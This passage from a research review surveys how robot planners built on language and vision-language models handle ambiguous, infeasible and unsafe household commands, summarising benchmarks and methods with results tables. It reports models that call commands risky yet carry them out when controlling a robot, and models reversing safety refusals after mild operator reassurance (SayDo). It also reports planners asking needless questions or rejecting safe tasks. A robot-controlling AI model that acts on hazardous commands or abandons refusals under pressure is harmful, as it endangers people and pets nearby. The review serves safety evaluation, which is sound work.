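With recorded views, each prompt raised the refusal rates for answerable and unanswerable questions by about the same amount, so the model declined more often but was no better at choosing when to decline. When the agent explored, the coarse prompt improved this choice slightly, but the detailed prompt made the agent decline almost every question. The detailed prompt still raised F1 for spotting unanswerable questions from 37% to 66%, which is about what an agent gets by declining every question.

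Wu and colleagues used a small, older model for the recorded views, so a current planner might do better. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on clear and ambiguous versions of data-science tasks, with mixed results. One prompt encouraged questions and the other discouraged unnecessary ones. When the missing detail was which column of data to predict, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the second prompt asked questions on 94% of the ambiguous tasks and none of the clear ones.

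This near-ideal result did not carry over to tasks where the missing detail was how the work would be scored. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification on only 5% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 on about none. Every combination of model and prompt did badly on at least one of the two kinds of task. A developer who tunes a prompt on commands that could refer to either of two cups therefore can't assume that it will work on commands that leave out a destination.

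The best evidence for prompting comes from Liang and colleagues' tests with kitchen commands. When the prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to list every option that fit a command, it rarely asked for clarification of clear commands. The model and task both differ from those in AbstainEQA, so the comparison is imperfect. But listing the options requires the model to compare the command with the scene, while just telling it that it may abstain does not.

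### Phrases that earlier conversation explains

A robot should use context to interpret some vague phrases instead of asking about them. If someone has been talking about a baked potato and then says "put a heated one in the sink", "one" refers to a potato, so asking what to put in the sink would be unnecessary.

Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, tested whether planners can work out vague references to objects. They took simulated household tasks that a small planner could already complete and had GPT-4o-mini write a conversation leading up to each one. They then replaced object names with pronouns or descriptions, so that a pen became "a writing instrument". In a milder version, only the final command is vague. In a harder one, the object's name appears once in the conversation and every later reference is vague. Some conversations also include a person or brand with a distracting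 name, such as "Mug Star", and others omit some of the relevant information.

Success fell by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points, depending on the planner. Many of the additional failures came from missing the target object. The GPT-4o-mini planner missed it in 7.1% of tasks when the command named the object and in 46.2% with the vaguest commands.

Jiang and colleagues then compared several prompts. The warning states that the command may contain vague phrases, which the model can work out from the conversation. The step-by-step reasoning prompt instructs the model to find each vague phrase, infer the object and restate the command before planning, all in one reply. Their own method, task-oriented context cognition (TOCC), uses a separate model call to turn the conversation and command into a short, explicit command for the planner. The table gives task success for Llama 3.1 8B with complete conversations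 and no distracting names.

| Prompt | Object named in the command | Only the command vague | Vague after first mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.1% | 22.1% |
| Warning | 46.8% | 29.0% | 22.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.3% | 30.9% | 22.1% |
| Examples | 39.2% | 28.3% | 21.4% |
| Restating first (TOCC) | 59.0% | 33.6% | 29.3% |

The warning made almost no difference here, and it may hurt performance when the command is already clear. For commands that name the object, Jiang and colleagues report 46.8% success with the warning in one place and 40.0% elsewhere in the paper. The higher figure probably comes from a variant that adds the warning only when the wording looks vague. They suspect that the plain warning makes the model treat clear commands as vague.

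TOCC did best, but its largest gain was on commands that already named the object. The planner did almost as well on those commands (57.7%) when it received them without any conversation, so most of that gain seems to come from removing the conversation. On the vague commands, TOCC added 3.5 and 7.2 points, which is useful but still leaves about seven in ten tasks unfinished.

Restating increased the time per planning step from 474 to 598 milliseconds, compared with 918 for full step-by-step reasoning. It didn't help every model, and it lowered success for one trained mainly on mathematics. The prompt comparison covered only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A current large model may work out what "it" refers to without help, so these results are most relevant to robots that must run a small model on board.

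REI-Bench scores only whether the robot completes the task, which is reasonable when the conversation identifies the object. The hardest version also omits the sentence that names the object. The best response might then be to ask which object is meant, but the planners have no way to ask questions.

### Checking each phrase before acting

Some newer systems replace general advice with a specific check. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for household robots that receive a new request while they are busy. Before the robot acts on the request, a language model compares each action phrase with the robot's list of skills and the known locations. The phrase passes if it matches exactly one skill and the place to carry it out is clear. Otherwise, the system is designed to ask a question rather than fill in the missing detail itself, and it offers a few options that the robot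 can perform. For "Turn off the lamp too", these might be the bedside lamp and the desk lamp.

Zhang and colleagues tested CIRRA on 120 written episodes. The robot should ask a question in 21 of them. In the others, it should interrupt its current task, fit the request into that task, or leave the request for later. The table compares CIRRA with a simple prompt that has the same model choose one of these four responses directly.

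| Model | CIRRA | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.8% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 87.5% |

With the largest model, CIRRA's lead shrinks from 22.5 points to about 4, so its additional components may matter less as models improve. CIRRA also reached 100% when it was given a correct interpretation of every request. Those interpretations had already resolved any ambiguity, so this result measures CIRRA's scheduling rather than its ability to notice unclear requests.

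There is no separate score for the 21 episodes that need a question, but the errors give some idea of how often CIRRA asks needless ones. With Qwen3-8B, it made 31 errors, most of which ended in a question, so it must have asked one in at least 16 of the 99 episodes that needed none. A needless question is usually better than a wrong action, but one in every six requests would be a lot in daily use.

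Some of the labels are also strict. In nine of the 21 episodes, the robot is expected to ask a question because of a rule that vague destinations never identify a room. It should therefore ask about "The kitchen recycling goes out too," even though most households have one place for it. It should also ask about "Also bring the toolbox up from the basement," but not about the same request for a flashlight. The wording doesn't explain this difference, though the robot's situation, which differs between the two episodes, may. Zhang and colleagues also tested CIRRA on a humanoid robot, but not with ambiguous requests.

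CIRRA's check concerns skills and rooms, while *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual objects. A vision-language model first turns the camera image into a scene graph, a structured record of the objects, their properties and their arrangement. The planner then searches the graph for what it needs, such as every red object or whatever is to the left of the apple. If a search for the red block returns two blocks, the result shows that the command is ambiguous and identifies the blocks to ask about.

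Their main measure counts the planner as right if it asks about an ambiguous command or carries out a clear one correctly. On simulated tabletop tasks, their method beat earlier ones by at least 4% on this measure, but some of that gain could come from carrying out clear commands better rather than from noticing ambiguity. Their ambiguous commands also include requests for absent objects, which count as infeasible in this report. The planner has a limited number of turns for searching and asking, and when they run out it has to produce a plan even if it is still unsure.

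## Can planners detect ambiguity that depends on the scene?

Models can spot vague wording fairly well when asked to, but they often miss ambiguity that depends on the scene. This kind of ambiguity can't be detected from the wording alone. "Bring me the chair" is clear in a room with one chair but ambiguous in a dining room with several. "Bring me the chair by the window" is clear in the dining room too, if only one chair is near the window.

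Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, compared ambiguity in the wording with ambiguity that depends on the scene, using 480 Japanese instructions, each paired with an image from a robot's viewpoint. Qwen3-VL, an openly available VLM, labelled as ambiguous 96.7% of the instructions with an unexplained pronoun and all of those that left the object out, such as "pass". When the instruction named an object and the image showed several of them, the model labelled only 32.8% as ambiguous. It labelled 94.4% of the clear instructions correctly, so it was not labelling everything ambiguous.

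A planner that receives only a list of objects, as in AmbiK, has even less information about the scene. The list "plant, plant, sofa" doesn't show which plant is to the right of the sofa, or whether both are.

A robot that can see the room may still not know what "right" means. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) distinguishes three possible viewpoints: the speaker's, the listener's and the reference object's. If a sofa faces the robot, a plant on the sofa's own right appears on the left of the robot's image. In *AlloEgo-VLM*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked five models where objects were, and 94.6% to 100% of the answers did not state the viewpoint. They then trained a model to describe positions from both the viewer's and the object's viewpoint. In six simulated scenes, a robot using this model found the target of commands like "find the plant right of the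 sofa" 78% of the time, up from 57% before training. However, the scoring usually treats the sofa's own right as correct, and a person may well mean their own. The training made the robot's default interpretation more consistent but did not teach it when to ask for clarification.

### Ambi3D: commands for 703 scanned rooms

Ding and colleagues' Ambi3D dataset has 22,081 commands for 703 rooms. A model has to decide from a scan or video of the room whether each command is ambiguous. The 11,601 ambiguous commands fall into four types.

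| Type | Commands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | 5,333 | "Bring me the cup" when there are several |
| Action | 2,302 | "Adjust the pillow on the bed", which could mean fluffing it or moving it aside |
| Attribute | 2,216 | "Move the comfortable couch closer to the wall" when there are several couches |
| Spatial | 1,750 | "Move the chair near the table" when several chairs are near it |

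The other 10,480 commands are clear. Many are hard cases that people wrote to look ambiguous but made clear with a qualifier. One is a request for "the teal storage box on the cabinet" in a room with several storage boxes. A model will misclassify these commands if it flags every command about a common object, or if it counts the boxes but ignores the colour. Ding and colleagues kept only commands on which three annotators agreed.

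### Untrained models lean to one side

Ding and colleagues tested ten models, six built for 3D scenes and four for video, without training them on the task. The table shows the share of commands that some of these models labelled correctly. The figures for ambiguous commands are calculated from the results for the four types.

| Model | Ambiguous commands | Clear commands | All |
|---|---|---|---|
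| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 2.8% | 98.4% | 48.1% |
| Robin3D | 7.4% | 94.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.4% | 78.2% | 56.8% |
| LLaVA-3D | 73.2% | 54.3% | 64.2% |
| LLaVA-Video | 91.6% | 20.5% | 57.9% |

A program that labelled every command ambiguous would score 52.5%, better than five of the six 3D models. Eight of the ten models called most commands clear, and none of those eight caught more than 28% of the cases in which several objects fitted the description. LLaVA-Video had the opposite bias, and a robot that followed its labels would ask for clarification on four in five clear commands. Two of the Japanese models that Cecchinato and colleagues tested were even more extreme, labelling all or nearly all instructions ambiguous.

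Some of the bias towards "clear" may come from the scoring. The models were supposed to answer 0 or 1, but some occasionally replied in words, and a program searched those replies for keywords. It looked for "clear" before "unclear", so if it used a simple text search, it would have counted "the command is unclear" as clear. It also counted any reply without a keyword as clear. If replies in words were as rare as Ding and colleagues suggest, the scoring can't explain why a model misses 97% of ambiguous commands.

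### Does fine-tuning teach a model to check the room?

Fine-tuning on commands from 649 Ambi3D rooms raised the ten models' accuracy considerably, to between 76.9% and 82.8% on commands from the remaining 54 rooms. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored highest, though before training it had called almost every command clear. Its low score before training evidently came more from defaulting to that answer than from an inability to do the task.

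It is less certain that the models learned to compare the command with the room. A language model wrote many of the ambiguous commands, following instructions to use adjectives like "nice" and verbs like "handle", while people wrote the hard but unambiguous ones. A fine-tuned model could score well by recognizing these differences in wording. Ding and colleagues checked that the length of a command doesn't predict its label, but they don't report how well a model could label commands from the text alone.

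Wu and colleagues tested whether a model relied on images to judge questions in AbstainEQA, their set of answerable and unanswerable questions about homes. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to decide whether to answer, and it was right 86.5% of the time. It scored 85.9% with random images and 86.5% with no images. A simple classifier that counted words also reached 85.9%. Certain words, such as "who", were strongly associated with unanswerable questions, so the model could decide without using the images. Asked "What shape is the mirror?", the fine-tuned model gave the same reply for a room with one mirror and a room with several.

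The models fine-tuned on Ambi3D may have the same weakness. A good test would pair each command with two rooms, one where it is clear and one where it is ambiguous. A model that relied only on wording would give both rooms the same label, so it would get exactly half of the labels right.

In *CLUE*, Abrini and Chetouani (2026) tried to tie the decision more closely to the image. As a VLM processes a command, it gives more weight, or attention, to some parts of the image than to others. With two apples in view, "the apple" produced two peaks of attention and "the red apple" only one. They trained a small network to detect ambiguity from maps of this attention, then tested it on 100 real photographs, each paired with one clear and one ambiguous command. The network was right 73.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for a version of the VLM fine-tuned to answer yes or no. Because each photograph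 appears with both kinds of command, a model can't succeed by relying on how cluttered the image is. But the two commands are worded differently, so the models could still have relied on the text alone.

### AmbiVer: counting the candidates first

AmbiVer, Ding and colleagues' own method, gathers evidence about the room before a VLM judges the command.

1. A language parser splits the command into an action, a target, attributes and relations. In "pick up the red cup near the sink", the target is "cup".
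2. The software selects about 100 frames from a video of the room, keeping a frame when the camera has moved or turned far enough since the last one.
3. An object detector searches each frame for the target and draws a box around every match.
4. The software merges boxes that seem to show the same object. Each box defines a line from the camera towards the object. If the lines from two frames pass within 30 cm of each other, at an angle of no more than 60 degrees, and the boxes are not too different in size, they count as one object.
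5. It keeps up to six objects and chooses the best view of each.
6. It builds an overhead map from a 3D reconstruction of the room.
7. Qwen3-VL receives the command, the map and the chosen views. It replies with a label, the type of ambiguity, a short explanation and, if useful, a question for the user.

Without training, AmbiVer labelled 66.2% of the commands correctly. The most comparable system, Qwen3-VL with eight ordinary video frames, scored 56.8%. LLaVA-3D came within two points of AmbiVer without using any of AmbiVer's steps. It was better at noticing when several objects matched a command (59.6% to 53.6%), but it wrongly flagged clear commands more often.

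Removing parts of the evidence shows what the judge depends on.

| Evidence given to the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 66.2% |
| No close views of the objects | 60.7% |
| Duplicate boxes not merged | 58.6% |
| No overhead map | 57.0% |
| No visual evidence at all | 54.0% |

Given only the words, the judge did barely better than a program that always answers "ambiguous". A video usually shows the same object many times, so merging those views matters. Without merging, a chair seen from the door and again from the window looks like two chairs, and the robot asks which one the user means.

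The merging rule can also make the opposite mistake and count two objects as one. If two cups stand 20 cm apart, within the 30 cm limit, the rule can merge a line to one cup from the door and a line to the other from the window into a single object. The limit is better suited to larger objects such as chairs. Ding and colleagues report that AmbiVer sometimes misses the ambiguity in "bring me the cup". They attribute this to the difficulty of telling identical objects apart in the map and close views, but the merging rule may also contribute.

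AmbiVer was more accurate than the other models in seven new scenes, three of them outdoors, scoring 71.5% on 2,079 commands. None of the other models beat the 64.3% accuracy that would have come from labelling every command clear.

On the 54 test rooms, AmbiVer scored 84.8%, two points above the best fine-tuned model. Ding and colleagues don't say whether they also fine-tuned AmbiVer's judge, but a rise from 66.2% would be surprising if they hadn't. The two-point lead is weak evidence anyway, because the same results contain an error. One model's macro-F1 is 1.7 points higher than its accuracy, which is impossible on a test set split so evenly between clear and ambiguous commands.

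AmbiVer takes 7.5 seconds per command, including about five for object detection. That is slow for a short request like "pass me the cup", but the delay would matter less before a long errand. AmbiVer also needs a video that covers the room, and it can't count objects not captured in the video.

### Looking again, asking or committing

Moving the camera can reveal a label that faces away, but it can't reveal which of three visible medicine boxes the user wants. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* tests a robot arm designed to handle both cases. The camera is mounted on the arm, and after each image a VLM chooses whether to look from another position, ask the user or commit to a target. The experiment compares four methods on each of nine tabletop scenes, for 36 trials in total. One comparison method picks a target from the initial image. The other two keep the camera still and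 ask questions, either proposing one candidate at a time or offering a choice between visible features.

| Method | Targets resolved | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Look, ask or commit | 9 of 9 | 3 |
| Ask about one candidate at a time | 7 of 9 | 9 |
| Ask about visible features | 7 of 9 | 8 |
| Pick from the initial image | 2 of 9 | 0 |

In five scenes, the first image showed the right object but not the detail that identified it, such as a letter on top of a box or the volume number of a book. The robot that could move its camera found the detail and asked no questions. The two methods that asked questions also got all five right, with one question each, so moving the camera saved the user some effort but didn't improve the result. It could also be slow, as with one pair of books with the same title, for which the robot needed 16 additional views.

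The robot had to look around in the two scenes where the requested box was outside the initial image. Asking "the white one or the striped one?" doesn't help if the right box is neither. In one of these scenes, though, the robot with the moving camera asked an unnecessary question. It told the user that the named medicine wasn't in view but still offered the two boxes it could see. The robot continued searching and found the box only after the user repeated the name.

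In the remaining two scenes, the user had to choose among three medicine boxes. The robot still had to ask which one the user wanted, but moving the camera let it read the packages and offer the medicines by name. One of the fixed-camera methods asked a question that few people could use to choose a medicine safely: "Do you mean the object on the right with a colorful pattern?"

Even a good question may not resolve the ambiguity. In one of these trials, the user answered that they wanted something for stomach and intestinal problems, which could describe both the probiotic tablets and the digestive tablets on the table. The robot chose one without asking again, and the trial counted as correct. Each method had only one trial per scene, so the experiment is better evidence that looking around can work than of how often it does. It also doesn't test whether the robot would waste time looking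 around after a clear command.

In *When to Make a Decision* (2026), a proposed design for mobile robots, the robot inspects an object if its detector has low confidence in what the object is, and asks a question if there are several similar candidates or the wording is ambiguous. This rule would often work, but it would make the robot ask about two books with the same title, when the useful step was to look for the volume number. A better test is whether the command already contains the detail that separates the candidates. If it does, as in "the first volume", the robot should look for that detail. If it doesn't, the robot should ask, since more images can only help it phrase the question.

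Looking at the user can also help a robot resolve an ambiguous request. In *Take That for Me*, Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) built a system for a household robot that turns towards a speaker's voice to see where they are pointing, then asks at most one question. They tested it on 90 requests in a mock home with 114 mapped objects. When the speaker started out of view, the robot identified the right object 53% of the time, compared with 32% without turning and 36% without asking.

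People given the same requests identified the object 98% of the time when they could ask a question and 86% when they couldn't. Even for "Bring me that", they succeeded in 67% of cases without a question, presumably because they could see the speaker's arm and eyes. A command that looks vague in writing may therefore be fairly clear to someone who can see the speaker. The robot identified the object in only 37% of these requests with a question and 13% without. Part of the problem was that GPT-4o, which wrote the robot's questions, kept asking what the object was used for, and the answer often left several candidates.

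### Questions that the robot's view cannot answer

AbstainEQA shows which kinds of missing information models notice, though it uses questions rather than commands. To measure how often people ask a robot unanswerable questions, Wu and colleagues had 50 volunteers watch videos of homes and write 500 questions. Of these, 32.4% had no reliable answer in the video.

The benchmark sorts its unanswerable questions into five types. The table shows how often six VLMs and a group of people declined to answer.

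| Problem | Example | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several things fit | "What is on the white cabinet?" with several white cabinets | 0–10.6% | 88.6% |
| Depends on taste | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 0.3–15.1% | 75.2% |
| False assumption | "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?" with no teddy bear | 0.9–39.7% | 94.2% |
| Needs physical action | "What is inside the box?" | 1.2–60.9% | 98.7% |
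| Evidence missing | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 2.6–86.3% | 99.1% |
| All | | 1.0–42.8% | 91.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest. These models are all more than a year old, and the standard prompt didn't mention declining, so current models can probably do better than these scores. The differences between types are more informative. Models did best on questions like "Who put the vase on the table?", which few videos of a home could answer, and worst when they had to notice a second white cabinet. Qwen3-VL had the same difficulty with the Japanese instructions.

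The five problems also call for different actions from a robot that can move. It can open the box, and if someone asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, it can go and look. But only the user knows which white cabinet they meant, so the robot has to ask, and it can't detect that ambiguity unless it has seen more than one white cabinet.

Unanswerable questions also disrupted the robot agent that explored homes before answering. It reached the intended place in 61% of runs, down from 77% with answerable questions, and processed 51 frames on average instead of 36. Wu and colleagues compared the agent's path for each unanswerable question with its path for the answerable version in 100 successful runs, and the change in length depended on why the question was unanswerable. When the evidence was missing or the question needed physical action, the path became longer in about 20 of 27 runs. When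 several things fitted the description, it became shorter in 18 of 35 runs and longer in only 10. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent stopped early because it had no clear target. It may also have stopped at the first match it found, before it could discover another.

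## Can planners tell ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe commands apart?

Planners can only sometimes tell these commands apart, and they have the most trouble with unsafe ones. Most current models classify a dangerous command as risky when prompted to assess it, yet many still act on it when they control the robot. Several methods sort commands before the planner acts, but each of the three that Derner compares leaves out either infeasible or unsafe commands.

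### Why the same question doesn't suit every faulty command

Asking a question can resolve an ambiguous command, but it wastes the user's time when the command is infeasible, because an answer can't make a missing cup available. If the command is unsafe, asking the same kind of question can cause harm. In the earlier example of the boiling water and the toddler, the user may not have noticed the child and may say yes to "Shall I put it on the table?" The robot learns nothing new about the hazard from that reply, but may take it as permission.

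In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) tested how easily a person can talk a robot out of a refusal. The benchmark has eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks in which an ordinary instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene, such as a curtain hanging just above a candle. When any of the six models refused, a scripted operator objected up to three times without mentioning the hazard. The initial refusals ended in the hazardous action 10% of the time when the models talked about an imagined robot in a chat, and 22% of the time when they controlled a robot step by step. Most of these reversals followed the operator's first reply, a mild reassurance such as "the fridge is fine" about a tube of Salmonella.

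Alt's operator was answering refusals rather than questions. A question is probably easier to override, since the robot is already asking for the reply that lets it act. But this depends on the question. If the robot asks "What is in the bottle?", the answer helps it judge the danger, whereas "Are you sure?" gets it only permission.

### CLARA: do fifteen plans agree?

In 2023, Park, Lim and colleagues proposed *CLARA*, an early method for sorting commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible without needing token probabilities. It shares its name with the 2026 framework mentioned earlier.

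1. The model receives the command, a list of objects and some worked examples, and writes the robot's next action. The software repeats this 15 times, each time with a different random selection of examples and a shuffled object list. If the command is clear, these changes should make little difference.
2. The software takes the object names from the 15 actions and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together. It measures the distance between every pair of vectors. The average distance is the uncertainty score.
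3. It compares the score with a threshold, which is the 80th percentile of the scores for a set of clear commands. A command with a lower score counts as clear.
4. If the score is higher, the model receives a description of the robot's skills and answers whether the robot can do the task. If it answers yes, the command counts as ambiguous and the model writes a question. Otherwise, the command counts as infeasible.

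Park and colleagues illustrate the score with the command "pick a block" and three blocks. In their example, the model runs three times instead of 15 and picks the yellow, red and blue blocks in turn. The distance is 2.5 between "yellow block" and "red block", 1.7 between yellow and blue, and 2.3 between red and blue. The score is their average, 2.17, which the paper prints as 2.1. If the model had picked the red block every time, the score would have been 0. The model then confirms that the robot can pick up a block, so the command counts as ambiguous and the robot asks how to choose.

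This design has two weaknesses. The threshold is set so that about a fifth of clear commands exceed it, and the robot will ask about many of them. More seriously, the software checks feasibility only when the plans disagree. If someone asks for a copper cup and the model picks the ceramic one all 15 times, the score is 0 and the robot goes ahead. It would also go ahead with a hazardous command if all 15 plans agreed, for example to put a knife in a toy box.

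### CLARA's results

Park and colleagues tested the method on SaGC, a set of about 5,200 commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. GPT-3.5 wrote the commands, and four people checked them. The table shows how often each method chose the correct label out of the three.

| Method | LLaMA 7B | GPT-3.5 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for the label | 36.2% | 37.6% | 53.2% |
| Show examples of questions and feasibility checks | 36.8% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
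| CLARA | 44.7% | 55.6% | 71.0% |

Asking LLaMA or GPT-3.5 for the label worked no better than calling every command infeasible, which would score about 37%. CLARA did better with all three models, but even with the best one it mislabeled three commands in ten. These models are several generations old, and a current model might do much better when asked directly for the label.

With InstructGPT, the uncertainty score separated clear commands from the other two kinds only slightly better than a score based on token probabilities (AUROC 0.870 versus 0.867). Its main advantage was that it also worked with GPT-3.5, which didn't provide those probabilities, though AUROC fell to 0.710. Park and colleagues attribute the better three-way accuracy to removing the clear commands before considering what the robot can do.

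They also trained a small text classifier on 1,000 labelled examples from SaGC, and it reached 92.6%. But when they trained it on two types of robot and tested it on the third, it averaged 33.3%, worse than the program that always answers "infeasible". The right label depends on the robot as well as the wording. For example, wiping a table is a routine task for the cleaning robot, but the massage robot can't do it.

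In 18 handover tasks with a real robot, six for each label, CLARA labelled 16 correctly with InstructGPT (89%) and 12 with GPT-3.5. The comparison methods got 13 and 10 right with InstructGPT. There were too few tasks for the exact percentages to mean much.

The failures suggest that the feasibility check is the weak point. A cleaning robot that could only clean and wipe received the command "Organize the desk". The model answered that the robot could do it and made up an "organize" skill, so the command counted as ambiguous instead of infeasible. In another case, a cooking robot received a command to clean the kitchen "after cooking a meal". The model accepted it, apparently because the robot could cook.

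CLARA can also mistake a search problem for an ambiguous command. In a simulated kitchen, the robot's task was to put a saltshaker in a drawer. After the robot found no saltshaker on the first counter, the model became uncertain about where to look next, and the robot asked the user where the saltshaker was. The command was clear, and the robot could have kept opening cabinets.

### How often do planners refuse unsafe commands?

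The standard early test is *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which has 750 tasks in a household simulator, 450 of them hazardous. Yin and colleagues tested nine planning systems running on GPT-4, without mentioning safety in the prompts. Of 300 hazardous commands that specified the objects and actions, such as "Break the Vase", the most cautious system refused 10%. Two others refused 7% and 5%, and the remaining six refused none.

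The planners often failed the hazardous tasks, but mostly because they planned poorly. Yin and colleagues estimated how much of this failure was deliberate by comparing success on hazardous tasks with success on similar safe ones. Refusals and apparently deliberate failures together stayed below 23% for every system.

The most cautious system refused 48% of commands at the most abstract of four levels of wording, but only 19% at the most concrete. For example, "Causing harm to property" is an abstract command, and "Placing eggs in the microwave and turning it on" is a concrete version of the same hazard. The lower refusal rate for concrete wording is a problem for household robots because people usually give them concrete commands.

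Later benchmarks put the hazard in the scene rather than in the wording of the command. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 simulated scenes in which carrying out the command would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the door's path. They tested twelve current vision-language models in two ways. In one, the model saw the scene and answered whether the command was risky. In the other, it controlled a robot arm and could refuse at any point. The table shows seven of the models.

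| Model | Called the command risky | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 87.3% | 27.3% | 37.4% |

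In the remaining attempts, the robot neither refused for safety reasons nor caused harm, usually because it couldn't do the task. That explains why Gemma 4 caused little harm despite never refusing. The best models are far more cautious than the GPT-4 systems of 2024, though the two benchmarks differ too much to compare directly.

Models refused 37.4% of the time when the original command stated the harm, but 18.2% when only the image showed it. They refused poisoning commands least often, 6.7% of the time. Most of those commands involve putting a closed medicine bottle or a cleaning product next to food or within a baby's reach, which looks like ordinary tidying.

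Of the models' refusals, 88% came before the arm moved, so refusal was mostly a response to the command itself. In about half of the harmful attempts, the model's notes contained no mention of the victim or the hazard.

Chang and colleagues asked the "risky" question only about hazardous commands, so their test, like RoboAbstention, had no control. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI agents for physical tasks, cites a small experiment by Grover that included harmless commands. The model in that experiment could tell the two kinds apart. When asked beforehand whether it would carry out each command, it declined all 15 hazardous ones and none of the 15 harmless ones.

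The same overview cites Sun and colleagues, who found that seven models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions presented as text requests. The models refused 25% when they had to write robot code, and 18% to 19% when they commanded the arm directly. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that on AGENTSAFE, an older benchmark, even models that were good at perceiving the scene refused almost nothing.

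In Alt's experiment, hazardous actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the robot simulator, but the entire increase came from three models with downloadable weights. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no measurable increase. Alt suggests that the developers of these three models may have included more situations in which the model acts in their safety training, though the experiment couldn't test this.

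Yin and colleagues tried to make plans safer by having GPT-4 inspect each step before the robot carried it out. This blocked some hazardous steps but also rejected many safe tasks. A current model might be more selective, but a developer would have to test it on harmless commands as well as hazardous ones.

### SafeGate: rules applied to a list of hazards

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that divides the work of checking commands between a language model and fixed rules. The model first lists what could go wrong, based on the command alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. Each time, it checks for physical and psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous after-effects, such as an object left where someone could trip over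 it. It also lists missing information and marks what is critical.

The software then matches each hazard to a library of templates, which specify how to prevent it. Finally, it works through these rules and stops at the first that applies:

1. If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, reject the command.
2. If nobody knows whether a severe hazard can be prevented, ask.
3. If a hazard has no template, stop until someone adds one.
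4. If critical information is missing, ask.
5. If the model is unsure whether a critical hazard exists, ask.
6. Otherwise, authorize the command.

When told to bring a bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom, SafeGate asks for more information because the bottle's contents are unknown. After the user answers, it can run the analysis again with the new information, which is safer than treating the answer as permission.

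Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate, which ran on GPT-4o, with two models that made the same three-way choice from a single prompt. "Deferred" in the table covers questions as well as requests for a new template. The last column is calculated from the others.

| System | Safe commands authorized | Unsafe commands rejected | Unsafe commands deferred | Ambiguous commands deferred | All decisions correct |
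|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 28.3% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 89.0% | 11.0% | 91.3% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 81.0% | 19.0% | 71.7% | 54% |

No system in the table authorized an unsafe command, so those commands were probably easy to recognize from the text. SafeGate's advantage was in authorizing safe commands. It deferred on only 13 of the 46 ambiguous commands, far fewer than plain GPT-4o. Obi and colleagues write that SafeGate authorizes the ambiguous commands it can resolve by reasoning, but according to their labels, the robot should have asked for clarification. If the three kinds of command were weighted equally, GPT-4o would average 77% and SafeGate 72%.

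The same team produced the test set and the first templates, so the test may have favoured SafeGate. SafeGate also has no separate category for infeasible commands. It classes a task beyond the robot's abilities as one kind of hazard, so a harmless request for a missing cup doesn't fit well anywhere in its rules.

### The TRUST-NAV gate: three risk scores

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, created TRUST-NAV, the navigation commands that Derner reused. They also built a gate that does the opposite of SafeGate, covering infeasible commands but not unsafe ones. A language model compares each command with a map of the home and gives three scores from 0 to 1. The ambiguity score, a, measures whether several places fit the command. The hallucination score, h, measures whether the command mentions things that aren't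 on the map. The conflict score, c, measures contradictions with the map, such as a request to go to the refrigerator in the bedroom. The overall risk is

R = 0.30a + 0.40h + 0.30c.

The gate rejects the command if h is above 0.80 or c is above 0.85. Otherwise, the robot asks a question if a is above 0.40. The remaining cases depend on the overall risk, R. The planner goes ahead if R is at most 0.30, the robot asks a question if R is above 0.30 but no more than 0.70, and the gate rejects the command if R is higher.

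The separate limits are there because one high score can still leave the average low. If someone asks for a piano in a home without one, the scores might be h = 0.9 and a = c = 0. Then R is 0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36, which would lead only to a question. The limit on h makes the gate reject the command instead.

With these settings, a command within all three limits has an overall risk of at most 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.695, so the final rule never rejects anything. If c is 0.85 and the other scores are 0, R is only 0.255 and the planner goes ahead. At 0.86 the gate rejects the command, and no score in between leads to a question. The planner can still ask or decline afterward, which provides some protection.

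Sobczak and colleagues tested the gate on 206 commands with GPT-5.4 Mini. They compared it with a plain planner that used the same model and could also ask questions or reject commands, but had no risk scores.

| Kind of command | Right response | Gate | Plain planner |
|---|---|---|---|
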